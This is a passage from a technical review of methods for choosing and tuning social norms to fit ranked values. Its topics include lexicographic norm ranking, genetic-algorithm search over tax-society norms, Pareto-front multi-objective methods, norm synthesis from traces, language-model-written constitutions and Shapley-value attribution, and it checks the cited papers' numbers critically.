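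The rule can even work against the top value. Suppose a one-way system makes the school street both safer and more convenient but is incompatible with five other norms, each of which promotes only safety. The one-way system has the list (1, 1) and the others have (1, 0), so it is alone in the first rank. Anti-lex-cel therefore ranks it above all five together. The council gets one safety norm instead of five because that norm also promotes a less important value. Under the doubling rule, the one-way system would score 3 and the five safety norms together would score 10.

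Serramia and colleagues (2021) accept that rewarding excellence suits some decisions better than others, and they leave methods that allow compensation between values to future work. The lexicographic rule seems most defensible when the top value is close to a right, such as not being detained without trial, and each norm that promotes it does so substantially. The rule fits street safety less well, because many small improvements can add up to more than one large one.

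### Adding degrees of promotion and demotion

The methods above consider only whether a norm promotes a value. A norm that slightly improves safety counts as much as one that prevents most accidents, and harm to a value doesn't count. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with multi-criteria lex-cel, in which the rule-maker gives each norm-value pair a label, such as high promotion, promotion, neutral, demotion or high demotion.

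For each rank of values and each strength of label, the method subtracts the number of values that the norm demotes from the number that it promotes. It puts the top-ranked values first and, within each rank, the strongest labels first. The school-gate norms might have these labels:

| Norm | Safety | Convenience | List of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | promotion | high demotion | (0, 1), (-1, 0) |
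| Permit deliveries | neutral | promotion | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| Permit stopping at the gate | demotion | high promotion | (0, -1), (1, 0) |

The method also ranks an imaginary norm that is neutral towards every value, and discards any candidate that doesn't rank above it. Permission to stop at the gate falls below this neutral norm because it harms safety. Anti-lex-cel and the integer program then rank sets of the remaining norms as before. The council still closes the street. If closure were impossible, it would now permit only deliveries, whereas the yes-or-no method would also permit stopping at the gate.

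Serramia and colleagues compare the three methods on hospital admissions in a society that ranks the right to life above austerity. The numbers in brackets are the promotion scores they assume for weighted selection. That method gives the right to life a weight of 1 and austerity a weight of 0.5.

| Norm | Right to life | Austerity | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | high promotion (1) | high demotion (-1) | 0.5 |
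| Admit the young | promotion (0.7) | demotion (-0.2) | 0.6 |
| Refuse the elderly | high demotion (-0.8) | high promotion (0.8) | -0.4 |
| Refuse everyone | high demotion (-1) | high promotion (1) | -0.5 |

Weighted selection chooses a norm that admits the young and no norm for the elderly. (The paper gives lower totals for the two refusals, which doesn't affect the choice.) The yes-or-no method chooses norms that admit the young and refuse the elderly, because it counts the money saved by refusal but not the harm. Multi-criteria lex-cel chooses norms that admit everyone.

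The labels clearly improve on the yes-or-no method here. The case for them over weights is weaker, since weighted selection would also admit everyone if the right to life had more than about 2.7 times the weight of austerity, instead of twice. Labels also don't correct a bad ranking. If austerity ranked first, multi-criteria lex-cel would treat refusing everyone and refusing the elderly as equally good, and would recommend one of them.

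The labels preserve the lexicographic priorities. A norm that slightly promotes safety, like the closure in the table, counts as beneficial no matter how much it harms convenience. Within a rank, one strong label outweighs any number of weaker ones.

Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to ten projects from Barcelona's 2021 participatory budget. The costs and votes are real, but the ranking of policy areas and the budget of 2.5 million euros are invented. Funding projects in order of votes, and stopping when the next one is too expensive, pays for only two. The ranked program funds eight, mostly because it searches for affordable combinations. The budget allows at most eight projects, and only two sets of eight are affordable. They differ only in whether they include park improvements or a bike lane, so the ranking of policy areas only determines which of those two sets is funded.

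### Where rankings and weights come from

All these methods start from a value system that someone else has supplied. Serramia and colleagues suggest first identifying which values matter in the context, then surveying people about their preferences, and then aggregating the answers. Each step involves a choice, and a single ranking for a whole society can hide groups that disagree about which value comes first.

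An algorithm from 2026 is designed to learn value systems from comparisons instead. People see pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and say which one they prefer overall and which one serves a given value better. From their answers, the algorithm learns several value systems for a society and a way of acting that fits each of them. So far it has been tested in synthetic environments. Such comparisons can provide the information that a ranking lacks. If residents say whether they would rather have the street closed or keep both permissions, the council knows whether their r is above or below 2, at least for these three norms.

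## How are the numbers inside norms tuned by simulation?

To set the numbers inside parametric norms, such as the amount of a fine, Montes and Sierra use a method with four steps:

1. List the variables that describe the state of the society.
2. Write the norms with their numbers left open, and give the range and constraints for each number.
3. Give each value a semantics function that grades the states of the society.
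4. Choose an optimization algorithm and, for each value, search for the numbers with the highest alignment.

Alignment here is the average grade of the final state over many simulated runs.

### A society of taxpayers and evaders

Montes and Sierra demonstrate the method on an invented society of 200 agents. Each agent's starting wealth is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. The agents are split into five wealth groups of 40, from group 1 (the poorest) to group 5 (the richest). At every step, the agents pay taxes into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the government redistributes all of it.

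Ten of the agents are evaders, who try to avoid the tax at every step. The other 190 always pay. Since no agent makes decisions, a higher fine cannot deter anyone and can only take more money from the evaders the government catches.

Four norms with 12 adjustable numbers govern this society:

| Norm | What it sets | Numbers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | share of their wealth that members of each group pay per step | 5 | 0 to 100% |
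| Redistribute | share of the fund that each group receives and splits equally among its members | 5 | 0 to 100%, adding up to 100% |
| Catch | probability of catching an evader in a given step | 1 | 0 to 50% |
| Fine | what a caught evader pays on top of the unpaid tax | 1 | 0 to 100% |

Evaders who cannot afford the full payment pay everything they have. The catch rate is limited to 50% because tax evasion is hard to detect.

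The two values are equality and fairness. The semantics function for equality is 1 - 2 × the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that divides the average difference in wealth between two agents by twice the average wealth. The index is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one agent owns everything. Fairness here means that evaders end up poor. Its semantics function is 2 × the share of the ten evaders who are in group 1 (the poorest), minus 1, so the grade is 1 if all of them are in that group and -1 if none are.

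A search has to improve on the scores of a society without taxes or fines, where nobody's wealth changes. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 1/3, which gives an equality grade of 0.33. On average, a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest group, which gives a fairness grade of -0.6. Montes and Sierra's simulations of this case gave similar alignments of 0.34 and -0.59.

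### How the genetic algorithm searches

Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the better ones. Each candidate is a complete norm system, with all 12 numbers filled in. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create 100 random norm systems that respect the limits.
2. Estimate the alignment of each one from 500 simulated runs of 10 steps.
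3. Draw two norm systems at random and make the better one a parent. Choose a second parent in the same way.
4. Combine the parents' numbers to create two new norm systems. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough for a new generation.
5. Replace the five worst new norm systems with the five best old ones, a technique called elitism, so that the search never loses its best find.
6. Return to step 2.

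The search stops when the best alignment passes 0.9, when 50 generations go by without a new best norm system, or after 500 generations.

For step 4, Montes and Sierra use intermediate recombination, which makes each number in a new norm system a weighted average of the parents' numbers. The standard version draws the weight at random between -p and 1 + p, and Montes and Sierra set p to 0.25. If the parents have fines of 40% and 60%, the new fine can be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Because new numbers can fall slightly outside the parents' range, Montes and Sierra leave out mutation, the random changes that genetic algorithms usually make to new candidates. Mixing the five redistribution shares separately can stop them from adding up to 100%, so they need an extra adjustment to keep the total correct.

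Many optimization algorithms follow the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Montes and Sierra have no formula for alignment in terms of the 12 numbers, so they cannot calculate a gradient. The grades also change in jumps. A single run has only 11 possible fairness grades, one for each number of evaders who could end up in group 1. A slightly higher fine usually leaves that number unchanged, and occasionally moves an evader into another group. The average over all possible runs may still be fairly smooth, and one could estimate its gradient by changing each number a little and simulating again. The genetic algorithm works without a gradient because it only compares norm systems with each other.

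If the search runs to its limit, it simulates

100 candidates × 500 generations × 500 runs × 10 steps = 250 million steps.

With 200 agents, that makes 50 billion updates of an agent's wealth. An ordinary computer can manage this because each update takes little arithmetic. The search examines at most 50,000 norm systems, whereas trying ten settings for each of the 11 numbers that can vary freely would require examining 100 billion. (The twelfth number follows from the other redistribution shares.) If each run of a more realistic simulator took a minute, the 25 million runs would take more than 47 years on one computer. In 2021, Montes and Sierra listed computational demands as a limitation, because even a few norms can create a very large search space.

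### What the search found

| | Search for equality | Search for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect, groups 1 to 5 | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% |
| Redistribute, groups 1 to 5 | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% |
| Catch | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An equality alignment of 0.95 corresponds to an average Gini index of 0.025, down from about 0.33. A fairness alignment of 0.93 means that, on average, 96.5% of evaders finish in the poorest group.

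Montes and Sierra attribute the equality result to the similar rates across groups. Richer agents pay more in absolute terms, and everyone gets back a similar amount. Leaving evaders aside, average wealth in the five groups starts at about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. One round of taxes and payments changes it to about 23, 38, 51, 65 and 76, so the gap between the richest and poorest groups shrinks from 80 to 52. Montes and Sierra also see the moderate rates as a compromise that moves enough money to narrow the distribution but not so much that rich and poor swap places.

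The result doesn't really establish that moderate rates are needed. Suppose that there are no evaders, every group pays the same rate t, and every agent receives an equal share of the fund. Each step then multiplies all differences in wealth by 1 - t and average wealth by 1 + 0.05t. After ten steps, the Gini index is

1/3 × ((1 - t) / (1 + 0.05t))¹⁰.

This gives an alignment of just over 0.90 for a rate of 17%, 0.98 for 30% and almost exactly 1 for 60%. Rich and poor never swap places, however high the rate. An undetected evader does get further ahead when everyone else pays a high tax, but the moderate rates may still simply be where the search happened to pass an alignment of 0.9.

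The fairness result is more surprising, because the catch rate and the fine are about the same as in the search for equality. Montes and Sierra suggest that the norms work by taking a lot of money from the upper groups, where undetected evaders end up, and giving it to the middle group, which is mostly law-abiding agents. Very little money goes to group 1, so evaders who land there stay there, along with the law-abiding poor.

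This explanation seems incomplete, since evaders pay the high taxes only when they are caught. A caught evader in group 4 owes 72% of its wealth plus the fine, and one in group 5 owes 66% plus the fine. The description of the fine doesn't make clear whether the 56% applies to the evader's wealth or to the unpaid tax, but either way the total exceeds 100% of the evader's wealth, so it loses everything. At a catch rate of 45%, only about one evader in 400 escapes detection for all ten steps. The high tax rates are therefore part of the penalty, which would explain why a higher fine wasn't needed.

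### Would another search find the same norms?

Montes and Sierra call these norm systems optimal, but the search stops as soon as it finds an alignment above 0.9, so better ones may exist. For the same reason, the scores of 0.95 and 0.93 don't show that equality is easier to achieve than fairness. Unlike an integer programming solver, a genetic algorithm can't prove that a solution is optimal, even if it runs for all 500 generations. Its best score may also be partly due to lucky simulation runs.

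Montes and Sierra report one result for each value. Their 2021 and 2022 papers list identical numbers, so the second paper isn't evidence of what a fresh search would find. For equality, a fresh search could easily end at different numbers, judging by the flat-tax calculation, in which every rate from 17% upwards passes the threshold.

The algorithm may also settle on one region early. With p = 0.25, standard intermediate recombination reduces the variance of each number in the population by about an eighth per generation, before selection reduces it further. Without mutation, nothing restores the lost variety. The final result can then depend heavily on the random norm systems the search started with.

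Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) adapted the tax society and tried four other evolutionary algorithms in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*. One of their norm systems scores 0.93 on equality with tax rates of 2%, 16%, 36%, 26% and 36% and a fine of only 22%. This fits the idea that many different tax systems produce similar equality, but the comparison is loose. The catch rate is almost 100%, although their description limits it to 50%, the listed redistribution shares add up to 269%, and the number of evaders varies at random.

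Riad and colleagues also ran each algorithm 30 times on the task of serving equality and fairness together. They measured the resulting trade-offs by hypervolume, for which higher is better. NSGA-II averaged 0.90, SPEA2 averaged 0.86 but varied about twice as much from run to run, and MOMBI2 averaged 0.03. But when the task involved five values, MOMBI2 was one of the two best algorithms. A rule-maker therefore can't assume that an algorithm that worked on one problem will work on another.

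Repeating a search from several random starting points is an easy check, at least in a society this small. If the searches end with similar alignments but different numbers, the rule-maker can choose among the results on other grounds, such as how easy each tax system is to explain.

### When each simulation is expensive

The method also works with search algorithms other than the genetic algorithm. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) treats the simulation as a noisy black box that takes in a policy and returns a score. Its simplest search is hill climbing, which tries settings close to the current one and moves to a new setting if the score improves by more than a set tolerance. Evolutionary and Bayesian algorithms can replace hill climbing without any change to the simulator.

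Bayesian optimization is designed for cases where only a limited number of simulations can be run. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (Munson, Dey and Mak, 2026) applies it to Sugarscape, a classic model of agents who harvest a resource. Hundreds or thousands of runs of even this simple model can take several hours, and a single run of a more sophisticated model can take minutes or hours. The paper's algorithm fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the policies simulated so far. The Gaussian process predicts the score of each untried policy and how uncertain that prediction is, and the algorithm uses both to decide which policy to simulate next. The genetic algorithm makes no such predictions and runs 500 simulations for every candidate, including very poor ones.

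Munson and colleagues report that their approach finds good policies quickly and improves on baseline techniques. Before optimizing, they test whether the best policy depends on conditions that the rule-maker doesn't control. In the tax society, one such condition is the number of evaders, which Montes and Sierra arbitrarily set to ten. They expect the optimal norms to depend on the society's composition. Munson and colleagues also advise against basing a policy on a single model.

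### Learning a norm from records of behaviour

A search over numbers can only adjust norms that someone has already written. For example, it could never add a cap on wealth to the tax society, even if the society would do better with one. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) addresses this limitation with a formal language that can express a wide range of rules. A program turns each description written in this language into a game, and game-theoretic analysis predicts the outcomes, which the rule-maker can grade as before.

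Norms can also come from data. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) starts with traces, which are recorded sequences of states. Each trace is labelled good or bad according to whether the behaviour met the system's objective. In the paper's example, the objective is to avoid traffic collisions. If collisions in the traces always happen at very high speed, the rule-maker can prohibit speeding. Prohibiting collisions themselves would be useless, because drivers don't directly control whether they collide.

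Norms in this approach have three parts: a condition that activates the norm, a state that it prohibits or requires, and a deadline. For instance, once a car enters the school street (condition), it must not exceed 30 km/h (prohibited state) until it leaves the street (deadline). The task is to find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace does.

Sometimes no such norm exists. Suppose a good trace passes through states A, B and C, and a bad one through A, A, B and C. The bad trace differs only in staying in A for an extra step, and a norm of this form cannot count steps.

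Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable norm exists is NP-complete. To show that the problem is hard, they translate a standard logic puzzle into it. The puzzle asks whether one can assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that every clause on a list holds, where a clause is a statement such as "x or y or not z". The translation for prohibitions works like this:

- A bad trace that goes directly from a start state to an end state, together with two one-state good traces, forces the norm to become active at the start and to prohibit the end.
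- Each variable gets two states, one for "true" and one for "false". Further traces ensure that exactly one of the two counts as a deadline.
- Each clause becomes a good trace that runs from the start to the end through the three states that would make the clause true. It avoids a violation only if at least one of those states is a deadline.

A suitable prohibition therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Finding a suitable obligation is equally hard, and so is finding the smallest change to an existing prohibition that makes it fit the traces.

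Tuning by simulation is not necessarily easier. The genetic algorithm keeps computation manageable by searching for a good score without proving that it is the best possible. Dell'Anna and colleagues likewise plan to look for norms that classify most traces correctly, and for faster approximate methods.

The approach that uses traces doesn't need a simulator, which helps when nobody knows how the agents work internally. But the traces record behaviour from before the new norm existed. If parents speed because they are late, a speed limit may lead them to save time by stopping in the middle of the road, and the old traces wouldn't show this. A simulator could predict it if its drivers respond to norms realistically.

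Other methods create norms while the system is running. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes one, IRON, which synthesizes norms that don't conflict with each other and generalizes them to keep the norm system concise.

### Language models as authors of norms

Recent work uses language models to propose norms that a simulation then tests. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one model acts as a tax planner for a simulated population based on US census data. It uses summaries of past results to propose a new tax schedule but, as in the tax society, sets only the numbers. Its final schedules produce about as much social welfare as those from Emmanuel Saez's theory of optimal taxation.

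In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) let a language model write the rules themselves. Each "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English, ranked by priority. Six agents, also run by a language model, gather materials on a small grid for two building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least. A constitution's score is 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × the survival rate − 0.2 × conflict, or zero if that sum is negative.

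The search resembles the genetic algorithm, except that the language model revises promising constitutions after seeing what the agents did under them. The best constitution tells agents to deposit materials immediately and to send messages only in specific cases. It averaged 0.556 out of a possible 0.6 over ten runs. A constitution based on the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249, because the agents spent 62% of their actions on communication and sharing. One that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.332.

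The last comparison gives the search an advantage. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude as knowing the objective, but their prompt explains only the game, not the score, whereas the search received scores throughout. The winning constitution is also the best result of five searches. Three searches with a single population reached 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and two with three populations that exchanged their best constitutions reached 0.530 and 0.577. The constitution that scored 0.577 did so over only two runs and later averaged 0.556. The worst search did worse than Claude's single attempt.

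Two runs per constitution is very few compared with the 500 in the tax society, but each run requires up to 180 decisions by a language model, so 500 runs of one constitution would take up to 90,000. When the search is over written rules, the form of the norms doesn't have to be fixed in advance, but every test takes much more computation.

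## How are several values served at once?

The tax norms that scored 0.95 on equality scored -0.28 on fairness. Under these norms, only 36% of evaders end up in the poorest group, and most become the richest people in the society. The norms that scored 0.93 on fairness still scored 0.60 on equality, because they impoverish many law-abiding agents along with the evaders, which narrows the distribution of wealth.

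A rule-maker who cares about both values can merge them into one score before the search, maximize whichever value the norms serve worst, or find all the best compromises and choose among them afterwards. Montes and Sierra tried the first two methods in the tax society. The table shows how each resulting norm system scores, with averages calculated from their results.

| Norm system | Equality | Fairness | Average | Product score | Lower of the two |
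|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.13 | -0.22 | -0.59 |
| Equality norms | 0.95 | -0.28 | 0.34 | -0.26 | -0.28 |
| Fairness norms | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Product norms | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Max-min norms | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

### Merging the values into one score

An aggregation function turns a state's grades for several values into a single grade. The simplest is a weighted sum, such as the constitution score that combined productivity, survival and conflict. A weighted sum assumes a fixed exchange rate between values. If fairness counts twice as much as equality, a gain of 0.1 in fairness always makes up for a loss of 0.2 in equality, even in a society that is already very unequal.

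Montes and Sierra wanted a high score only for societies that serve both values, so they multiply the two grades:

F(s) = f_eq(s) × f_fair(s), or -f_eq(s) × f_fair(s) if both grades are negative.

The special case is there because two negative numbers have a positive product. Without it, a state with grades of -0.8 and -0.8 would score 0.64, the same as a state with 0.8 and 0.8.

For positive grades, the product trades values off in proportion. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 in one grade compensates for a fall from 1 to 0.8 in the other, so a given loss matters more when a value's grade is already low. Two grades of 0.8 give a higher product than grades of 1 and 0.6, although both pairs have the same sum.

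The function fails when exactly one grade is negative. If equality is -0.5, raising fairness from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the product from -0.1 to -0.4. This happens in Montes and Sierra's results, where the equality norms do better than no norms on both values but have a lower product, at -0.26 compared with -0.22. This flaw probably did little harm to the search, which ended among norm systems with two positive scores, but it makes the function unreliable for ranking poor ones.

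Rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying would remove both the problem and the need for a special case. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of aggregation functions, the generalized p-means, that accept only positive scores:

M_p(x) = ((x₁^p + ... + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean of n scores is their ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the nth root of their product as p approaches 0, and their minimum as p approaches minus infinity. A lower p gives more weight to the worst score, so the rule-maker can choose a position between the average and the minimum.

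The search for the highest product score reached 0.66. The norms it found tax the poorest group at 2% and return 2% of the fund to it, tax the other groups at 56% to 79%, and set a fine of 77%. Montes and Sierra suggest that a high fine punishes evaders without hurting equality much, because it affects nobody else.

The 0.66 is lower than the 0.95 and 0.93 of the single-value searches partly because multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1 gives a number lower than either. The scores on the separate values, 0.71 and 0.88, are more informative. Their product is only 0.62, while in the other rows of the table the product of the two scores is within 0.02 of the reported product score. The 0.66 may therefore be slightly too high, perhaps because of lucky simulation runs.

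### Raising the worst-served value

Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm system N if Algn(N, v) ≥ d for every value v in the set. The highest such d is the alignment of the worst-served value. Equality and fairness are therefore compatible to degree 0.60 under the fairness norms and to degree -0.28 under the equality norms. The compatibility-maximizing norm system, or max-min norm system, makes this degree as high as possible:

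N‡ = arg max over N of the minimum over v of Algn(N, v).

The same genetic algorithm found norms that score 0.74 on both values. Montes and Sierra point out that they did not require equal scores, but these are a natural result because the search can keep improving as long as it can raise the lower score by lowering the higher one. Under these norms, agents split into two clusters, one with wealth above 50 units and one below, and all the evaders are in the poorer cluster.

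One norm system dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The product norms and the max-min norms don't dominate each other. The max-min norms score 0.03 higher on equality (a Gini index of 0.13 instead of 0.145), but the product norms score 0.14 higher on fairness (94% of evaders in the poorest group instead of 87%). Montes and Sierra concede that the max-min norms may not be much of an improvement.

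Most ways of weighing the two values would favour the product norms here. With the average grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the p-mean is higher for the product norms than for the max-min norms unless p is below about -38. Among the systems in the table, the max-min norms have the highest weighted sum only if equality counts between about 4.7 and 4.9 times as much as fairness, and even that narrow range could be due to rounding. Maximizing the minimum makes sense if no gain in one value can make up for a loss in the worst-served one, which is a strong assumption when the worst-served value is already doing fairly well.

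The max-min criterion also requires comparable scales. Montes and Sierra keep all grades between -1 and 1 to make comparison easier, but a shared range doesn't make a 0.74 in equality as good as a 0.74 in fairness. Suppose they had graded equality as 1 minus the Gini index, which also falls in that range. The product norms would score 0.855 on equality and 0.88 on fairness, and the max-min norms would score 0.87 and 0.74. The product norms would then do better on the max-min criterion, even though the society hadn't changed.

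Ties are another weakness. A system with scores of 0.74 and 0.74 has the same minimum as one with 0.74 and 0.90, so the criterion ranks them equally, even though the second is better on one value and no worse on the other. The rule-maker can fix this by comparing the second-worst scores whenever the worst ones are equal.

Maximizing the worst-served value resembles a principle of John Rawls, but Rawls was concerned with the worst-off people. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) applies his principle by having each agent consider how its behaviour affects the well-being of whoever is worst off. In two simulated harvesting scenarios, these agents learned norms that helped the least advantaged, and their societies had higher social welfare than societies of agents without the principle. Maximizing the worst-served value doesn't protect individuals in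 this way, because a value can itself require keeping particular people poor, as fairness does in the tax society.

### Whether to average first or last

The max-min search averages each value's grades over the simulated runs and then takes the lowest average. One could instead take the lowest grade in each run and average those. The second result can never be higher than the first, and the two methods can select different norms.

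Suppose that under one parking scheme, half of the school terms end with a score of 1 for safety and 0 for convenience, and the other half end with the opposite scores. Both values average 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. But one of the two values scores 0 in each term, so the average of the minimums is 0. A scheme that always scores 0.4 on both values would rank lower by the minimum of the averages but higher by the average of the minimums.

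In the tax society, the fairness grade of a single run moves in steps of 0.2, so no run can score exactly 0.74. If equality were 0.74 in every run, the lower grades could average at most about 0.70.

The same choice arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act under several objectives. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that the order makes no difference for linear functions, such as weighted sums, but can change which policy is best for other functions. *AETDICE* (2026) gives an example in which two actions each yield rewards with a product of 9, and a third yields rewards with a product of 16. Choosing at random between the first two produces average rewards with a product of 25, although the product in any single run is still 9.

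*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging first if the policy will run many times and its rewards accumulate, and averaging last if it will run only a few times or serve a different user each time. By that standard, averaging last seems better for a tax code, because residents live through only one history and don't benefit from a fair result in another simulated run.

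A rule-maker faces a similar choice over time and can either score each period separately or add up the periods and score the total. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) compares these options for a system that serves several zones over seven days. Scoring each period separately does not allow for reparation, in which a zone that did badly on one day gets more on another.

### Keeping every good compromise

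The third answer is to postpone the trade-off and try to find every Pareto-optimal norm system, meaning every system that no other available system dominates. Together, these systems form the Pareto front. In the table, only the society without norms is dominated. The other four rows could all belong to the front, unless some untested norm system dominates them.

Evolutionary algorithms need a way to decide which candidates survive when there is no single score. NSGA-II uses non-dominated sorting:

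1. Put every norm system that no other candidate dominates into the first front.
2. Set the first front aside and find the systems that none of the remaining candidates dominates. These form the second front.
3. Repeat until every candidate belongs to a front.
4. Fill the next generation front by front. If a front doesn't fit completely, keep the members that are farthest from their neighbours, so that the survivors cover a wide range of compromises.

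Riad and colleagues compared NSGA-II with three other algorithms. SPEA2 also ranks candidates by dominance, but it scores each candidate by counting how many others its dominators dominate. MOEA/DD combines dominance with a set of weightings that divide the search into different directions. MOMBI2 ranks candidates by how well they do under many weightings.

Their version of the tax society has five values, which belong to different parts of the society:

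- the government wants equality
- group 1 (the poorest) wants a low tax rate for itself
- group 3 wants fairness, in the sense of poor evaders
- group 4 wants its gain in wealth to be large relative to the redistributed fund
- group 5 (the richest) wants the largest possible share of all wealth

Group 2 has no value of its own, to show how other people's values affect it. The table gives each algorithm's mean results, first for equality and fairness alone and then for all five values. Hypervolume (higher is better) is the size of the region of scores that the norm systems dominate, measured from a bad reference point. IGD+ (lower is better) measures how far the norm systems fall short of the best front that all the algorithms found together.

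| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SPEA2 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

With two values, the hypervolumes of NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/DD are statistically tied, and NSGA-II is best on IGD+. With five values, NSGA-II is the worst on both measures and MOEA/DD is the best. This is likely because dominance becomes rare as values are added. If scores were random and independent, one of two norm systems would dominate the other half the time with two values, but only one time in 16 with five. Most candidates then land in the first front, so sorting by dominance hardly distinguishes between them. The weightings in MOEA/DD still give it a search direction. MOEA/DD seems the safest choice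 of the four, since it does well on both problems.

Riad and colleagues say that their method achieves better results than Montes and Sierra's, even though it serves two values at once. This may be true, but their numbers don't support it. Their main example scores 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness, which would dominate the max-min norms, but it breaks the limits on the catch rate and the redistribution shares, as does their norm system that scores 0.93 on equality. They also compare the example only with Montes and Sierra's single-value norms, and list a fairness score of 0 for the equality norms instead of -0.28.

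In an earlier version of their paper, Riad and colleagues examined which values conflict and found that norms chosen for fairness can also be nearly perfect for equality, because evaders are such a small part of the population, whereas norms chosen for equality often neglect fairness. The fairness scores in that version reach 7, although the formula cannot exceed 1, so only the general pattern is usable. The pattern is still plausible, because if all law-abiding agents owned the same amount and every evader owned slightly less, both scores would be close to 1. The trade-off in the tax society must therefore come from the norms, or from searches that stopped too early. For example, taxes apply to whole wealth groups, and an evader who escapes detection keeps the unpaid tax.

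Pareto dominance does not filter out extreme norm systems. In the earlier version, the best system for group 5 gives that group 99.9% of all wealth and scores -0.60 on equality. It is on the Pareto front because no other system serves group 5 better. Using the front avoids assumptions about how much each value matters, but someone still has to decide which wishes count as values.

### Choosing from the front

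A society can live under only one norm system, so Riad and colleagues let the 200 agents vote, and the system with the most votes wins. Each agent picks one of the norms at random as its priority. It gives that norm's number a high weight, such as 0.8, splits the remaining weight among the other numbers, and votes for the norm system with the highest weighted total. If the priority is taxation or redistribution, the agent uses the number for its own wealth group.

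This procedure ignores the agents' values. An agent whose priority is taxation votes for the system that taxes its own group most, even if it belongs to group 1, which wants to pay as little as possible. In the five-value case, the winning system taxes group 1 at 71%, the highest rate of any group. Voting on the scores for each value would be an easy improvement, since the optimizer has already calculated them.

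Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, leave the choice to the organization's decision-makers. They assume only that the right aggregation function rises when any value's score rises, so the best norm system must lie on the Pareto front. Montes and Sierra's product violates this assumption when one grade is negative.

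Their norm systems are protocols, which assign each action in each state a recommendation strength from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory). They show that finding the best protocols is equivalent to a multi-objective reinforcement learning problem if the next state depends only on the current state and action. An existing algorithm can then compute the front exactly, which evolutionary search cannot guarantee.

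One example is a firefighter at a burning building with four people inside. The simulation has 400 states and five actions, and the two values are professionalism and proximity, which means attention to the community's needs. Assessing the scene, putting out the fire and only then evacuating people scores 0.83 on professionalism and 0.12 on proximity. The Pareto front contains 50 protocols. The one with the highest proximity score begins with evacuation, and scores 0.48 on professionalism and 0.74 on proximity. A fire chief could compare 50 protocols on a two-dimensional plot, but this would be much harder with five values.

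Another possibility is to fix an order of values in advance, as in norm selection from a ranking. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) design environments that provably give a learning agent an incentive to respect several values while pursuing its own objective. Their simulated autonomous vehicle behaves differently depending on how they order safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective).

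Any of these choices can become outdated. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe keeping norms aligned with members' values as an open problem, because members come and go and their values change. If people only change how they weight each value, the rule-maker can pick another point from a saved Pareto front without a new search. The search has to start again if people adopt a new value or the population behaves differently.

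## How much does each norm contribute to the result?

A search returns a whole norm system, and the system's alignment score doesn't show which norms matter. In the tax society, the norm system that scored 0.95 on equality includes a fine of 61%, but the fine may have done nothing for equality. Switching off one norm at a time only partly shows which norms matter, because a norm's effect can depend on the others.

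Suppose a town has two norms against tax evasion. One sets the chance of catching evaders and the other sets the fine. Catching alone raises the alignment with fairness by 0.2, because evaders then have to pay at least the tax they owe. Fining alone adds nothing, since the town never catches anyone. Together they add 1. If the town starts with catching, catching adds 0.2 and fining adds the other 0.8. If it starts with fining, fining adds 0 and catching adds 1. The Shapley value of a norm is its average contribution over all the orders in which the rule-maker could add the norms:

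- catching: (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6
- fining: (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4

These numbers also follow from splitting the joint gain equally. Catching alone produces 0.2, fining alone produces nothing, and the remaining 0.8 requires both norms, so each gets half of it. If alignment is a sum of the norms' individual scores, as in the integer programs that select norms from a list, there is no joint gain and each norm's Shapley value is its own score.

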